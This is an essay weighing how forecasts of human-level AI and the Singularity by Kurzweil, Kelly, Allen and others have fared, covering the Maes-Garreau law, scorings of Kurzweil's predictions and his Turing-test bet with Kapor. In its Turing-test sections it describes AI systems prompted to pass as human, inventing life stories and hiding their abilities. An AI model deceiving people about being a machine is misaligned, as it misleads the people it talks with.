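Kelly doubted what a superhuman AI could do, while Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves doubted in 2011 that anyone would build one by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out their argument that fast hardware is useless without software to match a mind. To get that software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045.

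They called the main obstacle the "complexity brake". In a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they said that the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. They did not rule out a singularity but expected it to be "a very long time coming", according to the summary in *Existential risk from AI*.

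Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book. His answer, already given in that book and to Kelly in 2006, was that the design of the brain must be far simpler than the finished brain. The genome contains the design, and he estimated that it compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. This limits how much information the design can hold but does not show that the design is easy to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet people have studied the game for centuries. A genome also needs a living cell to read it, and the resulting brain needs years of experience.

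The blogger Lincoln Cannon replied more radically in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), arguing that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. He was right that understanding was unnecessary, but today's AI did not come from scanning brains. Scientists did not publish a complete map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, until 2024.

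Developers succeeded by the third route, creating something from scratch. They trained very large networks on text and on problems with checkable answers, and the networks learned to prove theorems, though nobody understands in detail how. Allen and Greaves had thought the complexity brake would apply to this route too. AI Impacts pointed out that they gave no measure of how fast AI was improving or how far it had to go, so their argument could not show that AI would fail to arrive by a particular date. Kurzweil was right that gaps in brain science would not stop AI, though he had expected the study of the brain to supply more of the methods than it did.

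### Kelly in September 2026

The progress of AI has hardly changed Kelly's view of the Singularity. In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026), the historian Nils Gilman describes interviewing him for a podcast. Kelly repeated his claim from twenty years earlier that people recognize a singularity only in retrospect. Language was one, he said, but nobody noticed at the time. He also argued that every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before takeoff, so the AI singularity will always seem about to happen.

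Kelly also sees some truth in the phrase "rapture of the nerds". He told Gilman that people expect AI either to make them immortal or to kill them all: "There's like nothing in between, which seems kind of silly to me." He still calls himself a protopian, and he joked that paradise would bore him.

Outcomes in between are possible, and people who warn of extinction can accept that. In the week Gilman published, Evan Hubinger, who leads AI safety research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity this decade above 10 percent, which could leave almost 90 percent for all other outcomes. A person can think the middle outcomes much more likely and still find a one-in-ten chance of extinction intolerable.

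Kelly's argument from hindsight explains why people keep feeling that a break is near. If growth is exponential, they will feel this whether or not a break is coming. But they would also feel it in the last year before a real break, so the feeling isn't evidence that they are wrong.

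## Forecast dates and how they have fared

A dated forecast can turn out wrong, which makes it easier to judge than a feeling that a great change is near. The table lists the main dates that Vinge, Moravec, Kurzweil and Kelly have given, with each man's age when his date arrives. Two of the forecasts use the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which.

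| Forecaster and year | Date | His age then | What would count | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | about 2010 | 61 | Computers with humanlike abilities | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | about 2020 | 72 | A computer passes the Turing test | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | 60 to 86 | Machines of greater than human intelligence | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2029 | 81 | Human-level AI that passes a strict Turing test | Open |
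| Moravec, 1999 | about 2040 | 91 | Robots that can replace people in every essential task | Not due |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2045 | 97 | The Singularity | Not due |
| Kelly, 2010 | 2040 | 88 | Connected machines outnumber all human brains in parts and links | Not due |

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalog, includes the date Moravec forecast in 1988, and *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* includes the one Kurzweil forecast in 1990. Between 1990 and 1999, Kurzweil moved his date for the Turing test from 2020 to 2029, and he has kept to 2029 since. Kelly's date is for the size of the network, not its intelligence.

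Other early forecasts of AI also set dates that were too early. The Archive quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, thought it more likely than not that an "ultraintelligent machine" would exist before 2000. But the Archive collects only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so nobody can use it to work out how often forecasters are right.

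### The Maes-Garreau point

Kelly suspects that personal hopes influence the dates. *The Maes-Garreau Point*, his 2007 piece on The Technium, describes how Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab wondered about colleagues who hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers. For a 1993 talk in Austria, she found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted such copying, and compared each person's predicted date with the year he or she would turn seventy. According to Rodney Brooks, who described the talk in a book, the years matched in every case. Maes did not write up the talk or keep her data, so nobody can check the result.

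The journalist Joel Garreau noticed the same hope in forecasts of other technologies, and Kelly named his hypothesis after Maes and Garreau. The Maes-Garreau point is the latest date at which a prediction can come true within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly sets it one year before the end of the person's life expectancy. His proposed law is that most favorable predictions about future technology fall before that point.

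Kurzweil was 51 when he published the 2029 forecast in 1999. An American man of that age could expect to live about 27 more years, so the latest date he could expect to live to see was around 2025. The 2029 forecast falls slightly after that, and the 2045 forecast for the Singularity falls long after it. He would see both dates if he lived to 100, and he has said he intends to live long enough to benefit from the technologies he predicts.

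With a researcher's help, Kelly collected all the Singularity predictions he could find. Half the predicted dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, assuming the predictor lived to 100. This is weak support for a law about "most" predictions, and living to 100 is a generous assumption. Kelly also had nothing to compare the result with. If a group of 45-year-olds scattered their dates evenly over the next 110 years, without considering their own deaths, half the dates would still fall within the next 55 years, before any of them turned 100.

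AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a better test using a collection of AI predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If everyone expected AI in the year they turned seventy, each extra year of age would shorten the predicted wait by a year, and the correlation between age and waiting time would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, which means older people expected AI slightly sooner, but age accounted for only about 0.03 percent of the variation in waiting time. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used a different method on an earlier version of the data and also found little sign of the law.

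The test has limits. AI Impacts points out that human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from death, whereas copying a mind might, so the law could still hold for the kind of forecast that Maes studied. An average over many forecasters also cannot show whether any one of them is engaging in wishful thinking. And forecasters can share a bias that has nothing to do with age. Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, no matter when they were made.

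AI Impacts suggests also checking whether people who think AI will be good for society expect it sooner than others do. Some of the shortest recent dates come from people who dread it. Gilman describes how the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a date that a wish to live forever does not explain.

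### How Kurzweil's predictions scored

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, makes many predictions about life in 2009, 2019 and 2029. Critics who have checked its predictions have given them very different scores for accuracy.

| Scorer | Predictions for | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% correct |
| Kurzweil, later in 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% correct |
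| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 42% true, 46% false |
| Volunteers on the website Youtopia, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 30% true, 57% false |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | More than half plainly false |

Kurzweil's 86 percent consists of 115 predictions he called entirely correct and 12 he called essentially correct, meaning a year or two late. Without those 12, his score would be 78 percent.

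Armstrong organized the first volunteer assessment, described in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), because he was dissatisfied with the ratings he had found online. He first judged ten randomly chosen predictions and found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. He then asked volunteers to rate the predictions on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. The nine volunteers rated different numbers of predictions, and one rated all 172. Averaging across people instead of ratings, so that the busiest volunteers no longer dominated, hardly changed the result. Malo Bourgon separately organized the harsher assessment on Youtopia.

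Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own record. For the 2020 assessment, Armstrong asked a new group to judge the predictions for 2019 against actual conditions that year. Kurzweil's twenty-year forecasts did clearly worse than his ten-year ones.

### One prediction, two scorers

Most of the gap between the scores comes from how people read and count the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be common in 2009. When Michael Anissimov questioned this, Kurzweil replied that many and perhaps most of the semiconductors then being made were 3D chips, and marked himself correct. The science journalist John Rennie marked the same prediction wrong in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), citing a 2008 market survey's forecast that such chips would make up about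 25 percent of the memory market and 6 percent of the rest by 2015. Both men knew that some stacked chips were on sale, but they disagreed about how many there had to be to count as "common".

If 40 of 100 predictions are clearly true, 30 are clearly false and 30 depend on how one reads words like "commonly", a generous scorer will put the accuracy at 70 percent and a strict one at 40. Kurzweil scores his own predictions generously. He predicted that people who spoke different languages would commonly use translation software on the telephone, and he counted this as correct because some smartphone apps had appeared at the end of 2009.

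Scorers also divide the text into predictions differently, which is why their totals range from 108 to 172. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. Counting the halves as two predictions gives one hit out of two. But it was easy to predict that local roads would stay conventional, so counting the whole statement as one failed prediction seems fairer.

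Rennie's main complaint was that vague wording leaves many of the predictions with loopholes. In a 2005 talk, for example, Kurzweil said that "by 2010 computers will disappear" because they would be small enough to fit into clothing and the surroundings. Taken literally, the prediction was false. If it only meant that phones and other small devices would take over many of a computer's jobs, that was already happening in 2005, because BlackBerry phones had gone on sale in 2002.

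He also thought that Kurzweil's most successful predictions were unoriginal. People praise Kurzweil for correctly predicting in 1990 that ordinary people would use computer networks for information and services, but by 1987 the French were using almost three million government-issued terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

The charge of vagueness is less convincing for the 1999 book because many of its predictions are quite specific. Kurzweil wrote that people would typically carry at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. Specific predictions are harder to get right, so a score of 42 percent could reflect real skill. It could also reflect very little, because nobody knows what an ordinary well-informed person would have scored. One of Armstrong's readers suggested asking non-experts which of Kurzweil's new predictions they believe, then comparing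 the results ten years later. Another recalled reading the 1999 book in high school and marking in the margins which predictions seemed right. If that copy still exists, it would provide a small comparison made without hindsight.

Kurzweil objected to Anissimov's original list because it singled out seven doubtful predictions from 108. He was right that nobody can calculate a success rate from predictions chosen by a critic. The volunteer assessments avoid this problem, although some volunteers may not have known which technologies were already on sale.

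### Misses that came true late

Several of Kurzweil's failed predictions came true later than he forecast. In a 2020 comment on Armstrong's post, a reader noted that good speech recognition, real-time captions in glasses and translation apps for ordinary conversation had arrived only in the previous few years. The reader thought Kurzweil was much better at predicting software than biology or hardware such as nanotube computers. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but they use ordinary roads, and the intelligent highways he predicted have still not arrived.

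Some of Kurzweil's forecasts have been nearly on time or slightly too cautious. In the 1980s he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion in 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. He expected the turning point for solar power around 2010, and solar electricity in Spain reached the price of grid electricity in 2012.

Whether a late success should count depends on the forecast's purpose. A late success is good evidence that Kurzweil understood which technologies were possible. But he took up forecasting because inventors fail when their timing is wrong, and anyone who had started a business in 2000 to sell real-time speech translation would probably have gone bankrupt long before the technology worked.

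Kurzweil's later dates also depend on whether the delay is fixed or grows with the length of the forecast. Suppose a ten-year forecast from 1999 comes true after twenty years. If his forecasts always run ten years late, human-level AI should arrive around 2039 instead of 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expected in 1999, it should arrive around 2059. The evidence from 2026 suggests that the 2029 forecast will be off by much less than either of these delays.

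### The 2029 forecast

itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report from September, says that Kurzweil still expects human-level AI around 2029 and the Singularity by 2045. He now says that human intelligence could grow a millionfold by then. Like his "order", this has no unit, so it is unclear what would count as success.

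In 1999, many experts thought 2029 was far too optimistic a date for human-level AI. By the end of 2026, it looks conservative for some kinds of work. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, and some software engineers now spend their days supervising AI agents instead of writing code. jefftk (2026) notes in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now estimates that an intelligence explosion will start in 2027. If that is right, Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 will have been correct, and Kurzweil's sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity will probably be too long.

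The forecast that AI will reach the human level by 2029 looks quite likely to hold if the standard is most of the intellectual work that people do at a computer. If the standard also includes physical tasks, such as fixing a leaking pipe in an unfamiliar house, AI also needs a good robot body, and Kelly thinks humanoid robots are still about ten years from maturity.

Kurzweil deserves a lot of credit for this forecast, because he named a year three decades ahead and kept it when progress seemed slow. His reasons have held up less well, since AI progressed without a detailed understanding of the brain and without computing becoming as cheap as he projected.

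### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil has also bet that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet against him in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the first bet run by the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. The $20,000 at stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

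The test is much harder than the usual versions. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules:

1. A committee chooses three judges and three human contestants. None of them may use machine intelligence, and the judges must not know the contestants.
2. Each judge exchanges text messages with the computer and with each of the three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
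3. Each judge decides whether each of the four is human or machine, and ranks them from least to most human.
4. The computer passes if it fools at least two judges and its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

All the contestants may invent their life stories, and the computer has to, because answering honestly would reveal that it is a computer. Kurzweil or a committee member can call for a test before 2029 by raising the money for it.

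Jones and Bergen ran a shorter version for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Participants talked for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then said which one was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like a particular kind of person, participants chose it over the real human 73 percent of the time. They chose GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used as a baseline, 21 percent of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time. Success therefore depends heavily on whether anyone has prepared the system to pass as human.

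This result does not settle the bet. A machine can avoid most awkward subjects for five minutes, but in two hours a judge can return to an earlier answer, ask about the contestant's childhood in several ways and look for contradictions. Kurzweil himself has insisted on a hard test, and was stricter about it than when he graded his own book. When the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed in 2014, Kurzweil rejected the claim. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

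Kapor gave two main reasons for doubt. He could imagine a machine winning a quiz show, but thought one was far less likely to combine ideas in new and imaginative ways. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against that view. He also argued that a machine could not learn most human knowledge from books, because it comes from having a body and emotions and people never write it down. This is still his better argument, because a judge can ask what it feels like to carry a sleeping child upstairs. But people have written a great deal about such experiences, and a machine only has to describe them as convincingly as a stranger would.

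The bet is still open as of December 2026. Barnett (2020, *Longbets series by 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test*) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus who would win. In October 2025, they gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance.

Kurzweil could be right about human-level AI and still lose the bet. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) notes that researchers largely stopped using the test as a formal benchmark years ago. Companies generally want their chatbots to admit that they are machines, so somebody would have to prepare one that pretends to be human for hours. It would also have to hide abilities that humans lack, such as translating a poem into nine languages in four seconds.

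### The longevity forecast

Kurzweil's forecasts about aging have a much worse record. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year, a condition called longevity escape velocity. This had not happened by 2011. In his 2024 book, he expected "the most diligent and informed people" to reach it by around 2030. In interviews in 2026, he named 2032 (Hopewell, 2026, *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*), 21 years later than his original date.

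Medicine adds only a few months of life expectancy for each year that passes. Kurzweil expects AI to speed this up by designing drugs and by simulating the body well enough to produce in hours the safety data that clinical trials take years to gather. Other researchers are more cautious. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for longer lives, puts the odds of such a speedup at about even by the mid-to-late 2030s, and the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050. S. Jay Olshansky, who studies aging, considers dramatic life extension implausible in this century.

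It would be hard to tell whether the forecast had come true in 2032. Nobody has a list of the most diligent and informed people, and if some of them are still alive in 2040, they may just have good genes. Death rates would be a better test. An adult's yearly risk of dying rises by about 9 percent a year, doubling roughly every eight years. To offset this, medicine would have to cut the death rate at every age by about 8 percent a year. In rich countries the rates have generally fallen by 1 or 2 percent a year. A sustained fall of 8 percent a year, even in a small group with excellent care, would be strong evidence for Kurzweil's forecast.

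This is also the forecast to which the Maes-Garreau law should be most relevant, because it concerns Kurzweil's own survival. He is 78 and would be 84 in 2032, within the normal life expectancy of a man his age. He would have to reach 97 to see the Singularity in 2045, so he has a strong personal reason to hope that the longevity forecast comes true first. His hope does not make the forecast false, but together with the earlier miss, it is a good reason to ask for more evidence than a trend in computing.

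### Kelly's own forecasts

Kelly has given fewer dates than Kurzweil, so he has had fewer chances to be wrong. In *The Inevitable* (2016), he predicted that by 2026 Google's main product would be AI instead of search. Measured by revenue, he was wrong, because search advertising still brought in more than half of the revenue of Google's parent company in 2025. But Google now answers many searches with AI-written text, so a person searching may be using both products at once. This ambiguity is the same kind of loophole that Rennie found in Kurzweil's predictions.

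Kelly also predicted, around 2008 and again in *The Inevitable*, that the first genuine AI would arise across the Internet's billions of linked chips instead of in a stand-alone supercomputer. He was largely wrong about the hardware, because companies train their leading models in huge data centers full of specialized chips. But those models learned from text that millions of people had put online, so he was partly right about the source of the intelligence.

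Kelly borrowed the date of 2045 in his 2008 essay on thinkism from Kurzweil. The essay's only prediction of his own was that there would be no instant discoveries, and this prediction failed in mathematics.

Kelly was much more willing to name dates in a talk in China on 22 September 2026. The table is based on Sina's Chinese news report of the talk, *凯文·凯利：未来五年，99%的AI可能不会直接面对人类* (2026).

| Forecast | Due by | What is unclear |
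|---|---|---|
| AI doctors may enter most people's daily lives | 2028 | Whether asking a chatbot about a rash counts |
| A personal AI agent that is always on, perhaps in smart glasses | 2029 | How many people must have one |
| 99 percent of AI never deals with people directly | 2031 | Whether to count programs, computing or text |
| More money may flow through AI agents than through the human economy | 2031 | Which payments belong to which economy |
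| Exoskeletons, worn frames that add strength, become common | 2031 | What "common" means |
| Humanoid robots mature | about 2036 | Which tasks they must do |

The forecast about money is the boldest, and its meaning depends on what counts. Currency markets turn over more than $7 trillion a day, much of it through automated systems, while the world produces a little over $100 trillion of goods and services a year. If currency trading programs count as AI agents, the forecast came true long before Kelly made it. But if only new purchases by agents acting without human approval count, it would require a huge change in five years.

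Kelly admits that these predictions may be wrong, and says that people have to imagine a future before they can build it. The day before the talk, he had published *Predicting the Present* (Kelly, 2026), a collection of quotations from the first five years of Wired, in which he concluded that predictions of the future are really predictions of the present. One quotation, from 1995, took for granted that computers would match human intelligence by 2008. In another, from 1993, Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab expected more than one in ten people to wear head-mounted displays on buses, trains and planes within five years.

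Kurzweil predicted displays in eyeglasses for 2009, and Kelly now suggests that smart glasses could carry personal AI agents by 2029. Such glasses have seemed only a few years away for more than three decades. They may finally arrive because AI now gives them something useful to display.
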